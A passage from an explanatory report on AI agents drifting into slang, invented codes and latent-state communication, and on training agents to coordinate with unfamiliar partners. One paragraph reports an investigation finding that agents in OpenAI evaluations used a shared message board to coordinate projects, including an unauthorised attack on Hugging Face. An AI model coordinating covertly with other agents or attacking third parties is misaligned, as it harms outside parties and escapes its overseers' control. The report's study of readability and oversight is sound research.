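| GPT-5.5 | About 50% at the peak | "Clean null": a verified absence that counts as evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% at the peak | "Name-first": putting one's own name to a claim |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | About 20% at the peak | "Forge-smith": an agent that builds tools for others |
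| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% for almost the whole run | "The ledger remembers": past actions will count |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Under 5% for almost the whole run | |
| Grok 4.3 | The world collapsed on day four | |
| Mixed models | | "Cold read": an independent check that settles disputes |

Agents used "clean null" 863 times, "name-first" 1,065 times, "cold read" 1,472 times and the warning about the ledger roughly 5,000 times. SmarterArticles traces that warning to an agent running on a Mistral model, and the Mistral world was one of the most readable. A group can therefore repeat a catchphrase thousands of times and still be easy to follow.

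Baronchelli points out that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Still, some of the expressions fit the town's incentives. According to SmarterArticles, the second run had a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system. Agents that can lose their standing often have reason to talk about trust, responsibility and independent checks, which is what "name-first", "cold read" and the ledger are about.

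Repetition may explain much of the remaining drift. The run used more than 850,000 model calls and nearly 50 billion tokens, or almost 60,000 tokens per call. Most of this must have been text that the agents read, since messages and actions are far shorter. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so an odd phrase that gets into the agents' memories is likely to come up again. The town's rules did not reward agents for writing text that an outside reader could follow.

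Downes (2026) notes in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* that the agents used less slang when different models took part. Copies of one model make similar associations, so a metaphor that occurs to one may be clear to the others, while a different model may need a plainer explanation. However, GlossoGen's agents passed languages between stronger and weaker models, so mixing models may delay drift without preventing it.

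This evidence is weaker than GlossoGen's. The company ran each world once, and the worlds differed in their models, not their incentives, so the run can't establish which rewards caused the slang. As of late September 2026, the company hadn't released the full transcripts, and outsiders couldn't repeat the count of unreadable messages. The agents also weren't shown to be hiding anything, despite the headlines. Baronchelli describes the unclear messages as a mixture of compressed text, shared metaphors and technical jargon with no clear referent.

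### A new language, short English or jargon?

People may not understand a message because it uses abbreviations, jargon or a new language. A chess player abbreviates "the knight moves to the square f3" as "Nf3", which someone who doesn't know the notation can't read. A lawyer's "consideration" is jargon, an ordinary word with a special meaning in their trade. A new language has different words from English and different rules for combining them. Three simple tests would help tell these apart.

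| Test | Abbreviated English | Jargon | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the message to an English speaker who knows the task | The reader can often restore the full sentence | The reader follows the grammar but misses key terms | The reader can't follow it |
| Add a short glossary | It helps with the less obvious abbreviations | It is usually enough | The reader also needs the rules for combining words |
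| Ask the agents to describe something new | They shorten an English description | They put familiar terms into English sentences | They combine known parts in a way that teammates understand |

Most of the phrases from Emergence World look like jargon. One Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The sentence is baffling until the reader learns that "cold hands" are independent reviewers. It then reads as ordinary English with a strange metaphor for a paper that improved with each of three reviews. SmarterArticles calls this compression, but the term fits "clean null" better, because it would have been shorter to say plainly that the paper had passed three independent reviews.

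Some messages may have had no precise meaning. Researchers could test this by replacing a phrase with a plain paraphrase, or removing it. If the receiving agents act the same way, the phrase was decorative. Researchers could also show the messages to a fresh copy of the same model with no memory of the town. If the copy understands them, the agents were relying on associations they already shared and didn't need to develop a convention. Shared associations are worth checking for because the language changed so quickly in the Gemini, GPT and Claude worlds.

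GlossoGen gives stronger evidence of a new language, because its agents combined parts systematically and formed new words. The string "@D8fB" isn't enough evidence on its own, because if each character abbreviates an English word, it is closer to chess notation. A compositional code can also be a rearranged form of English, with new symbols in place of the old words. To rule this out, researchers would need to find patterns that don't follow English word order or categories. An untrained reader couldn't understand the code in either case.

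The postmortems could make such a language easier to decode than it looks from the messages alone. If the agents agree on their conventions in English, a record of that discussion serves as a glossary. A person who saw only the later rounds would have to learn the language from how the agents use it, as GlossoGen's newcomers did.

Baronchelli describes a third case, from outside the laboratory simulations, drawing on an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood. During evaluations at OpenAI in 2026, agents found a shared message board and used it to coordinate projects, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They developed rules for identifying themselves and sharing files, and words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" gained practical force among them. This jargon was readable English, and although it didn't cause the attack, it helped the agents organise it.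 A language therefore needn't be opaque to help agents do something nobody authorised.

### Drift by design and drift by neglect

Some developers want agents to leave ordinary language, as with the compact symbolic languages in *When LLMs Develop Languages*. A training reward with a length penalty and no readability term also pushes agents away from ordinary language, although its designer may have wanted only shorter English. In both cases the pressure is deliberate, and it makes the agents' language less readable unless something else prevents that.

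Facebook's designers didn't intend their bots to drift from English. They assumed that agents with a good command of it would keep using it, but the reward depended only on the deal, and both partners could change. Emergence World also gave agents no incentive to be clear to outsiders, though its designers had set out to see what agents would do over several weeks. GlossoGen falls between accidental and planned drift, because its researchers deliberately created time pressure but didn't ask for a code.

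Companies could create GlossoGen's three conditions through ordinary decisions about cost and quality. They may set a token budget to save money, choose the strongest available model, and have agents review each job and keep shared notes for the next one. None of these decisions is about language, and the people who make them may not be the ones who later have to read the messages. The risk of drift is highest where the same agents repeat similar work many times, because a new word saves the most there. A developer who wants such a team to stay in English has to give it a reason to, such as a partner that understands only English.

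## How much do agents gain from languages of their own?

Supporters of specialised languages argue that AI agents could do better without ordinary English, because it takes many tokens, leaves out much of what a model has computed and lacks words for some kinds of data. Experiments give each point some support, but the gains from specialised languages often shrink when the agents that use English are also brief and well trained.

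### The case against human language

A language model needs another pass through its network for each token it writes, and the receiver then has to read the result. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) timed three agents that each read long articles and wrote a message for a fourth. With an 8-billion-parameter model on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), the reading and writing took a median of 73 seconds, before the fourth agent began its own work.

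Zhou and colleagues consider lost information the greater problem. They describe writing as a function that turns a model's internal state into a message. Different states can produce the same message, so the receiver can't reliably work out which state produced it. An agent that is 95% sure a file is corrupt and one that is 60% sure may both write "the file looks corrupt". If the receiver guesses the wrong state and then writes to a third agent, the errors add up. Zhou and colleagues conclude that better prompts can't remove this loss, because it comes from using text at all.

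*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, puts the limit on what one token can carry at 15 to 17 bits. The model picks that token from a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that takes up more than 40,000 bits.

But the size of a hidden state doesn't measure how much useful information it holds. A photograph of the word "yes" can take up millions of bits and still give the reader only one word. The receiver needs only what matters for its next step, and the sender can write "I'm 60% sure" if the doubt matters. Liu also notes that a message of many tokens can carry more, so text loses information mainly when messages have to be short. A richer channel also wouldn't fix every failure that Zhou and colleagues blame on language. They cite agents that report finishing a task they never carried out, but if the agent's internal state is wrong, an exact copy of it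 passes on the same mistake.

### Describing a flag in ten characters

Flags are a good test of whether English lacks convenient words, because many contain shapes and arrangements with no short name. Carmeli and colleagues tested four vision-language models on flags, photographs and computer-generated scenes of simple solids, using the referential game in which GPT-4o coined "blorple". The receiver chose from ten images, so a random guess would be right one time in ten. Each condition had 300 rounds.

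In one condition, the sender was told to invent a concise language for the ten images. It wrote a small dictionary, shared it with the receiver and then described the target. One entry defined "Trianglora" as a triangular shape with a sunburst at the top. With descriptions of about ten characters, pairs of GPT-4o agents found the right flag 89% of the time using invented languages and 79% using ordinary English. The invented languages also did better than English on photographs, but not consistently on the scenes of solids, where a short dictionary often couldn't cover several objects at once.

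English matched the invented language's accuracy when messages could be longer. Using English, GPT-4o's accuracy on flags was 94% with a limit of five words and 97% with a limit of 100. The invented language therefore made messages shorter, but it didn't let the agents express anything that English couldn't.

The ten characters also don't include the dictionary. GPT-4o's dictionaries had 10.6 entries on average, about one per image. If every definition were as long as the one for "Trianglora", a dictionary would take nearly 500 characters. If each coded message saved 20 characters compared with equally accurate English, the agents would have to exchange about 25 messages to make up for the dictionary's length, but each round of the experiment used a new set of images.

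A receiver that didn't know about the new language lost 10 to 15 percentage points on flags, enough to cancel the gain, and 30 to 40 points on the scenes of solids. Without the dictionary, 15 volunteers given one-word descriptions found the right flag 43% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

The researchers compared different pairs of models in a separate condition, which showed that agents can also make their messages hard for outsiders to interpret. These are the results for flags when GPT-4o was the sender:

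| Receiver | With the sender's dictionary | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL | 94% | 43% |
| Pixtral | 88% | 22% |

Copies of one model can partly guess what each other's invented words mean, so teams of different models depend much more on a shared dictionary. Once the receiver has the dictionary, its general ability can matter more than its similarity to the sender. When Pixtral described photographs and shared its dictionary, Qwen2-VL understood it better than another copy of Pixtral did (81% versus 72%).

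### How a model sends its internal state

Agents that use an invented vocabulary still have to exchange tokens, whereas in latent communication they send internal states directly. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, Interlat. One agent plans a household task in a simulated home, and another carries it out.

The sender writes its plan as usual. Just before it picks each token, the system saves the hidden state from the model's last layer, which is a list of numbers. A 400-token plan therefore yields 400 lists.

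The receiver can't use these lists directly, because they come from the sender's last layer and have to go into the receiver's first. A small network called an adapter converts them. The system places the converted lists in the receiver's input, between two markers, where the words of the plan would otherwise go. The receiver then writes its actions in ordinary tokens, as usual.

The receiver also has to learn what the lists mean. Its training minimises

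task error − λ₁ × effect of swapping the message + λ₂ × distance from behaviour with the text plan

The λ₁ term rewards the receiver for reacting differently to the right message than to one from another task, so it doesn't learn to ignore messages. The λ₂ term keeps the receiver's behaviour close to what the same plan in words would produce. Du and colleagues also mixed words from the plan into the messages during training. Without this mixing, success on familiar tasks fell from 70% to 33%, and without the adapter it fell to 4%.

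So far the sender has saved no time, because it still composes the whole plan. To shorten the message, Du and colleagues trained another model to produce a fixed number of hidden states, sometimes only eight. The model feeds each state back in as its next input, without choosing any tokens.

Other systems send a KV cache, which holds the numbers a model stores at every layer for each token it has processed. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how to join the sender's cache to the receiver's and renumber the positions so that they form one sequence. The receiver can then continue from the sender's text without having to process that text itself. This works directly only if both agents run the same model.

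Caches are also bulky. For the model that Rossi and colleagues timed, the cache takes 144 kibibytes per token, while the token needs only a few bytes. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reduces the amount of data sent by transmitting the cache from a single layer.

Liu gives a simple condition for when a transfer is worthwhile:

time saved > set-up time + message size / bandwidth + time to align + time to insert

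A full cache for 10,000 tokens would take about 39 seconds to send over a 300-megabit Wi-Fi connection, but only about 3 milliseconds over a fast link between GPUs in one server. Sending caches therefore makes more sense inside a data centre than between companies.

DroidSpeak, an early step in this direction from 2024, let models with the same architecture reuse each other's caches for a prompt. This avoids repeated processing, but both models were going to process the same text anyway, so the cache gives the receiver essentially no new information.

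### What Interlat gained

Du and colleagues measured how often the receiver completed its household task. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| What the receiver had | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full latent message | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The same plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| A text plan, after full training on such plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Latent message of eight hidden states, from a trained sender | 66.4% | 60.5% |
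| Latent message from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |

On familiar tasks, latent messages scored 3.4 points higher than the receiver with full training on text plans, but on new tasks they scored only half a point higher. Du and colleagues found that latent messages scored 36.9% on a set of mathematics problems, while training on text plans scored 38.4%. Latent messages were ahead only on the hardest problems, by less than one point.

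The paper reports that compression makes communication up to 24 times faster. This figure compares a message of eight hidden states, which took 0.39 seconds to produce, with Interlat's own full-length message of about 440 hidden states, which took 9.19 seconds. At the full-length message's rate, the sender could write about 19 tokens of text in 0.39 seconds, enough for a short instruction. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from shortening the message, which can also be done with text.

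The short messages were also much less useful. With the version that gave the 24-fold figure, the receiver completed 57.5% of new tasks. The version in the table was even faster, at 0.20 seconds, but its receiver did no better on new tasks than one that got no message.

### Larger gains on long documents

Rossi and colleagues' CacheBack method has produced much larger gains without any training. Three agents read different Wikipedia pages, at least 120,000 tokens in total, and a fourth combines what they send. For one question, they have to find the highest elevation in each of the five largest US states.

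The fourth agent first sends its question to the others. CacheBack then measures the attention from the question's words to each position in what a sender has read, and passes on the positions with the highest scores. Simply averaging attention across the question's words would miss some important positions. For example, the word "elevation" may give high attention to a number that gets almost none from the other words, so CacheBack gives extra weight to positions that matter to only part of the question.

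The researchers compared this with agents that saw the same question and wrote text reports. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required part. The times are medians for 50 questions submitted together and include time spent waiting for a free processor.

| Model | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with CacheBack | Time with text | Time with CacheBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.7% | 55.3% | 612 s | 192 s |
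| Ministral 3 14B | 38.7% | 59.3% | 1,537 s | 193 s |
| Gemma 4 12B | 52.0% | 59.3% | 603 s | 201 s |
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 38.7% | 50.0% | 131 s | 102 s |

The receiver clearly used what it was sent. In a test that kept one position in sixteen, accuracy fell from 46% to 23% when the researchers used an unrelated question to choose the positions.

However, the two kinds of message differed in length as well as form. In the Qwen test, CacheBack kept a quarter of the positions, so the receiver got at least 30,000, far more than a written report contains. Most of these positions stand for words in the source documents. CacheBack can send them as token numbers, which convert directly back into fragments of the original English.

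Much of the gain may therefore come from quoting the sources instead of summarising them. A fairer comparison would be with a program that finds the relevant passages and copies them as text. CacheBack makes a strong case against having agents write long reports for each other, but a weaker case for giving up human language.

### When English gets the same advantages

*HyLaT* has one of the cleanest comparisons because it trained a text-only team and a latent team on the same data. Three agents, each running a one-billion-parameter model, debated questions over two rounds.

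| Team | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| English, no extra training | 49.5% | 1,248 |
| English, trained | 58.4% | 505 |
| Latent, trained | 56.2% | 57 |

The latent team used 22 times fewer tokens than the untrained English team and was nearly seven points more accurate. But training alone cut the English team's token use by a factor of 2.5 and made that team more accurate than the latent one. The latent channel accounts for the remaining ninefold reduction, and the time per question fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.7, but accuracy was about two points lower. HyLaT's own design, which mixes text with latent messages, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

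Structured text isn't necessarily short. When the researchers told untrained agents to use formats such as JSON, a common way of labelling data for programs, the agents used 1,718 tokens per question, more than in plain English. The *Optima* experiments showed that a length penalty shortens messages more reliably. Anyone who claims that agents need their own language to save tokens should therefore compare such agents with ones that have learned to write briefly.

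The differences between methods also shrink when they are run in the same set-up. *LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested text, Interlat and LatentMAS, which passes on KV caches, with three specialist agents and a receiver. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 75.6% for text, 75.9% for LatentMAS and 74.4% for Interlat. The paper's own method, also called LatCom, reached 76.3%. Its 2.46-fold speed-up was measured against LatentMAS, not text.

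A latent message can help for reasons that have little to do with its content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, replaced messages in LatentMAS with ones the sender had produced for a different question. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the right message raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15 points compared with no message, and the wrong message raised it by 8.3. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 40 problems, the gains were 10 and 8.1 points. The samples are small, and 10 points on 40 problems is only four answers, but the results show why a control with the wrong message is useful. Interlat passes that test on familiar tasks, where a message from another task was no better than none, perhaps because its training rewards the receiver for telling messages apart.

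Most of these systems also rely on agents that are alike. Twelve of the 18 works in Liu's survey assume that both agents run the same model. Interlat shows that the models can differ. A Llama receiver trained on a Qwen sender's messages completed about 71% of both familiar and new tasks, as it did with messages from a Llama model. But someone has to train the receiver for the new sender, and both models have to expose their hidden states. Customers who can reach a closed model only through its text interface can't use the method.

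The timings for Interlat and HyLaT leave out training. Suppose training the latent-only team in the HyLaT experiments took 100 more GPU-hours than training the English one. The latent team saves 4.8 seconds per question, so it would make up for the extra training time after about 75,000 questions. A busy service could answer that many in a day, but a team set up for one project never would.

### Has any task clearly benefited?

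In 2024, Brendon Boldt and David Mortensen reviewed the applications of emergent communication, in which agents develop a language while working on a task. They found no task that it had definitively helped. Since then, there has been little evidence that languages made of words or symbols help. The language that Carmeli and colleagues' agents developed outperformed English of the same length, but in a game and with a dictionary that wasn't counted in the comparison. GlossoGen's agents invented a working language under a deadline designed to reward short messages. Neither experiment shows that a team doing ordinary work would do better with its own language than with concise English.

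The case for latent messages is stronger. CacheBack helps with a practical task, answering questions from long documents, but its agents pass on what they have already read rather than develop a language. The latent-only team in the HyLaT experiments is closer to emergent communication, because training shaped its messages around the task. Its ninefold saving over trained English is the best evidence that such messages can be worth having, but so far that result comes from debates between copies of a very small model. A test with larger models, different partners and an English-speaking team trained to be brief would show how much of the saving remains.

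## How can agents be trained to be understood by partners they have never met?

Two agents that train together can communicate perfectly with each other but do no better than chance with any other partner. With four objects and four symbols, for example, a pair settles on one of the 24 codes that give each object its own symbol. If each pair reaches its code by chance, a sender from one pair and a receiver from another will agree on an average of one object in four, the same as if the receiver had guessed without reading the message. Whatever code the sender uses, 9 of the receiver's 24 possible codes agree with it on no objects, 8 on one, 6 on two and 1 on all four.

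A larger vocabulary makes new partners less likely to understand each other. Two random codes agree on one object on average, however many objects there are, so with 100 objects the receiver gets 1% right.

### Why training scores hide the problem

Most multi-agent training is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with the same partners it will work with later. The score measures only whether these partners understand each other.

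Cross-play shows whether agents understand partners they did not train with. Researchers train several pairs separately, test every sender with every receiver, and enter the scores in a grid. The diagonal holds the original pairs' scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses such a grid to identify conventions. It treats a convention as a set of strategies that all work with one another, much as any two French speakers can talk to each other.

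Agents can perform far worse with new partners than with the ones they trained with. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. Out of a maximum score of 25, the agents averaged 23.97 with their usual partners and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent gave a colour hint that meant "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

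### Other-Play: practising with relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play agree on one of the nine and score 1. When paired with a stranger trained the same way, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that strangers can both single out, so they should choose it.

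Self-play looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise the pair's expected score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now does badly, because its partner's lever 3 may be any of the nine.

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so the researchers randomly relabelled them separately for each agent in every training game. A private rule such as "a blue hint means discard" then fails, because the partner may see the hint as green. A hint that a card is blue still works, because the relabelling changes the card and the hint together.

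| Training method | Usual partner | Partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether a card is safe to play or discard. On its own, it helped more than Other-Play, probably because it encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards rather than private signals.

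The researchers also recruited 20 board game club members who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The sample was small, but the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in two.

Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on labels. One agent in the study used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a secret signal that still works however the colours are relabelled. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) also found, in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, that several incompatible strategies can tie for the best Other-Play score, and that the method gives agents no consistent way to choose among them. For example, if one lever paid 0.9 every time and another paid 1.8 half the time, both would average 0.9, and no relabelling would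 turn one into the other, so two agents could each follow Other-Play correctly and pull different levers.

### Codes that a stranger can work out

With the four objects and four symbols, agents trained with Other-Play don't learn to communicate. If the symbols are interchangeable, relabelling them makes every message meaningless, so the receiver can only guess. Agents that have never met can share a code only if something they both know makes one code stand out.

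In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) used the energy needed to send messages and the frequency of events to train agents to communicate with new partners. Suppose four objects come up with frequencies 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and four symbols take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of energy to send. Matching the most common object with the lowest-energy symbol, the next most common with the next lowest, and so on uses an average of 2.0 units per message. The other 23 ways of assigning the symbols all use more, up to 3.0 for the reverse order. Two agents that have never met can therefore find the same code by looking for the one that uses the least energy.

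Their main test had five goals and 17 possible actions. One action was the cheapest, and the others formed four groups of four, each group with its own cost. Pairs trained by self-play picked one action from a group arbitrarily, so a new partner might not recognise it. The scores are the average probability that the receiver gave to the right goal:

| Method | Training partner | New partner |
|---|---|---|
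| Always guess the commonest goal | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Self-play | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Other-Play, given the groups | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Quasi-Equivalence Discovery | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With a new partner, receivers trained by self-play did worse than if they had ignored the message. Quasi-Equivalence Discovery works out which actions are interchangeable, so a person doesn't need to list them. It trains several pairs by self-play, looks for relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's, and uses those relabellings for a round of Other-Play. It repeats these steps until agents do about as well with new partners as with their own.

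The method needs messages that differ in cost and goals that differ in frequency. With free messages and equally common goals, it scored 0.20, the chance level for five goals, as expected from the 24-code arithmetic. With only one of these conditions, it scored 0.20 or 0.27.

Penalising longer messages usually favours specialised languages, but it can also help strangers converge on a common one if they know which messages are penalised least and encounter the same events equally often. Otherwise, the code with the lowest penalty for one agent is the wrong code for the other, as with Team A and Team B in the economic model.

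Agents may fail to find the best code even when one exists. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) studied simulated agents that expressed ten meanings through body movement. Outside observers trained on a whole population of these performers but saw only the energy of each movement. They understood new performers about 34% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common meaning. Training the performers to save energy beforehand barely changed this. Accuracy rose to about 61% when performers with this training also developed their codes with partners that saw the whole movement, while the outside observers still saw only its energy. Even then, the researchers had to tell the observers which feature of the message mattered.

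### Do larger groups develop clearer languages?

Another approach is to train agents with many partners. If 100 senders and 100 receivers practise in random pairs, every receiver has to understand every sender, so the group tends to settle on one code. But a second group of 200 is no more likely to settle on that code than on any of the other 23. When members of the two groups meet, they still get one object in four right on average. Population training can therefore produce a common language within a group without helping its members talk to outsiders. Hu and colleagues found that population training didn't produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi.

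Another reason to try larger groups was that larger groups of people tend to develop more regular languages, which should be easier for outsiders to learn. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, describe an experiment in which Limor Raviv and colleagues split about 150 people into groups of different sizes to play a communication game. The larger groups developed simpler and more consistent languages.

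Neural networks didn't show the same pattern. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) increased the number of agents, the size of the dataset and the difficulty of the task. According to *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022), it found no systematic benefit from larger groups, either for handling new objects or for ease of learning.

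Rita and colleagues suspected that the simulated groups were too uniform. When all agents learned at the same speed, increasing the population didn't improve the language. They then varied how often each agent updated its network, so that some learned faster than others. When this mixed population grew from 2 senders and 2 receivers to 20 of each, the senders' messages became much more alike, and a measure of compositionality rose by 22% on average. A sender that learns quickly has to adapt to receivers that learn slowly, and a regular code may be easiest for those receivers to follow.

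However, the result doesn't show that larger populations are always better, because the best small population, with fast senders and slow receivers, still had a better language than the large mixed ones. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also note that training with more diverse partners often fails to prepare agents for new ones. Much depends on whether the training partners resemble those the agents will meet.

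### Languages that newcomers learn quickly

If a stranger can't understand a code at first, the code should at least be quick to learn. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) tested a simple way to encourage this. A sender used two-symbol messages to describe 32 objects, which combined eight colours with four shapes. Every 6,000 training steps, the researchers replaced the receiver with an untrained one, so the sender had to teach its language 50 times over 300,000 steps. In the comparison group, the sender kept the same receiver throughout.

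Both groups reached about 97% success, so task reward alone didn't distinguish them. But new receivers learned the repeatedly taught languages faster. These languages were also more regular. On a measure of whether similar objects get similar messages, where a perfectly regular language scores 1, they scored 0.59 and the others scored 0.51.

Regular languages are easier to learn because the learner has less to memorise. If one symbol stands for the colour and the other for the shape, the learner has to memorise 12 meanings instead of 32. It still can't guess them, because eight symbols allow more than 135 million fully regular codes, counting both possible orders of colour and shape. A new partner therefore still needs a learning period, though a shorter one, when the language is easy to teach.

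Larger groups didn't help here either. With ten receivers, regularity stayed at about 0.56 when the researchers replaced them one at a time, and rose to 0.59 only when they replaced all ten at once. A sender with nine experienced receivers apparently has little reason to change its language for one newcomer. The same may be true of a team that occasionally takes on a new agent.

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, encouraged a common language more directly. Each of their agents both speaks and listens, and is rewarded partly for describing a scene with the word it has just heard for that scene. Without a reward like this, an agent can understand a word and still use a different one itself. The researchers gave imitation a fifth of the weight they gave understanding, which they found best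 balanced success with shared usage. The more widely a population shared its words, the more easily new agents learned them.

An agent could also learn each partner's language separately. In experiments by Thomas, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (*Multi-lingual agents through multi-headed neural networks*, 2021), ordinary agents largely forgot their first partner's language while learning a second, but agents with a separate output layer for each partner kept both languages. However, every pair developed a different language, so four senders and four receivers could end up with 16 languages, and each agent had to know which partner it was talking to.

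### What language models change

Agents built on language models start out sharing a language with partners they have never met. If two agents both use "red square" in its ordinary sense, they don't need to choose among 24 codes. The problem returns when they need a convention that English doesn't provide.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) with a game in which Alice sees whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall and Bob has to name the animal. They gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. Using the light scores 10 if they already agree on what it means. If they don't, Bob is right half the time and they average zero, whereas removing the wall guarantees 5.

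Several leading models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, identified either meaning as arbitrary but then treated "on" as naturally meaning the cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated it as naturally meaning the dog. The smaller models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually made the safe choice. Newer models weren't consistently better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

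Telling the models that their partner was a copy of themselves made matters worse. The rate at which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, although it had no consistent meaning for the light. Carmeli and colleagues found that different models also have more trouble guessing each other's invented words.

Agents that have never met can use familiar labels to coordinate. In another game, models that wrote their strategies as computer code matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order and coordinated almost perfectly, while older methods that ignored the labels had to choose a safe option. But such cues can conflict. In the game with the cat and the dog, some programs matched the animals to the light's states by alphabetical order, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. The alphabetical pairing would also reverse in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze*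 (cat).

Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short written rule to avoid any signal that could just as well mean something else. Developers can agree on such a rule without knowing what their agents will have to do, just as they could agree to use Other-Play. With the rule, the models in the cat and dog game consistently removed the wall and scored 5. Across nine games, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six and GPT-5.2 in five. The rule could also make agents too cautious. In games where partners had time to establish a convention as they played, the agents kept taking the safe option instead.

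The best recent results come from agents that had time to test their strategies. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents two hours to write and revise a program for each game. In the Overcooked layout where self-play scored 172 with usual partners and 36 with others, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 198 with usual partners and 191 with others. Programs written by models from different companies also worked together. These results are consistent with the cat and dog results, because a kitchen has physical features that suggest sensible roles and players can watch each other and adjust, while a single flash of light provides neither.

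In Hanabi, knowing a convention helps agents mainly when their partners use it. Chirra and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1's programs with a bot that follows rules published by a community of human players. The programs averaged 14.87 points without a description of those rules and 20.25 with one. The bot averages 21.05 when playing with itself. With other bots that had learned from records of human games, the description raised or lowered the four models' scores by only about a point.

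The same experiments show that cross-play can be misleading when all the partners come from one training method, because agents that have never met can still share habits from that method. Agents trained with a method that keeps their choices more random averaged 24.43 with partners from other runs and 24.48 with their usual partners, but scored only 4.41 with the bot that follows the players' rules.

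### How conventions spread and change

Agents can also build a common language through repeated meetings. In Baronchelli's original naming game, simulated agents collect competing names for an object. When a listener already knows the speaker's word, both drop the alternatives. Many names coexist for a long time, and then one rapidly takes over without a central authority picking it.

City St George's described 2025 experiments in which Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put language models in groups of 24 to 200 agents. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters. The groups often favoured particular names even when individual agents started with no preference. Agents committed to another name could convert the rest, but the number needed depended on the model and on which name was already established.

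There is no universal tipping point, because the threshold depends on how agents choose names. Suppose each ordinary agent remembers its last five encounters and uses whichever of two names it heard most often. A simple calculation shows that in a large population where anyone can meet anyone, a committed group of about 17% is enough to replace the established name. If agents remember only three encounters, 11% is enough. The threshold approaches half as memories get longer, and it would also change if agents preferred one of the names. A 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues found a tipping point of about 25% in groups of people.

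When a common language rests only on habit, a company that supplies a fifth of the agents in a market might therefore change what a word means for everyone, either deliberately or through a software update. A published standard at least gives the other agents a fixed meaning to return to.

When two established groups merge, neither group's code starts with an advantage. In a 2003 study by Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer, pairs of people repeatedly identified office photographs from descriptions and became much faster as they developed shorthand. When the researchers merged pairs that had developed different shorthand, the merged groups were slower and did worse than participants had expected. They could still communicate in ordinary English, whereas two agents that have only their own symbols share no language to fall back on. Newcomers in GlossoGen learned the team's language by seeing it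 used, but that also takes several rounds.

### What does it cost to prepare for strangers?

Like a common code in the economic model, training for strangers pays once an agent meets enough of them. If it loses some performance with familiar partners and gains some with unfamiliar ones, the break-even share of encounters with strangers is

loss with familiar partners / (loss with familiar partners + gain with strangers)

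Applied to the experiments in this section, the formula gives very different answers:

| Change | Familiar partners | Strangers | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever game: Other-Play | 1.0 → 0.9 | 0.11 → 0.9 | 11% |
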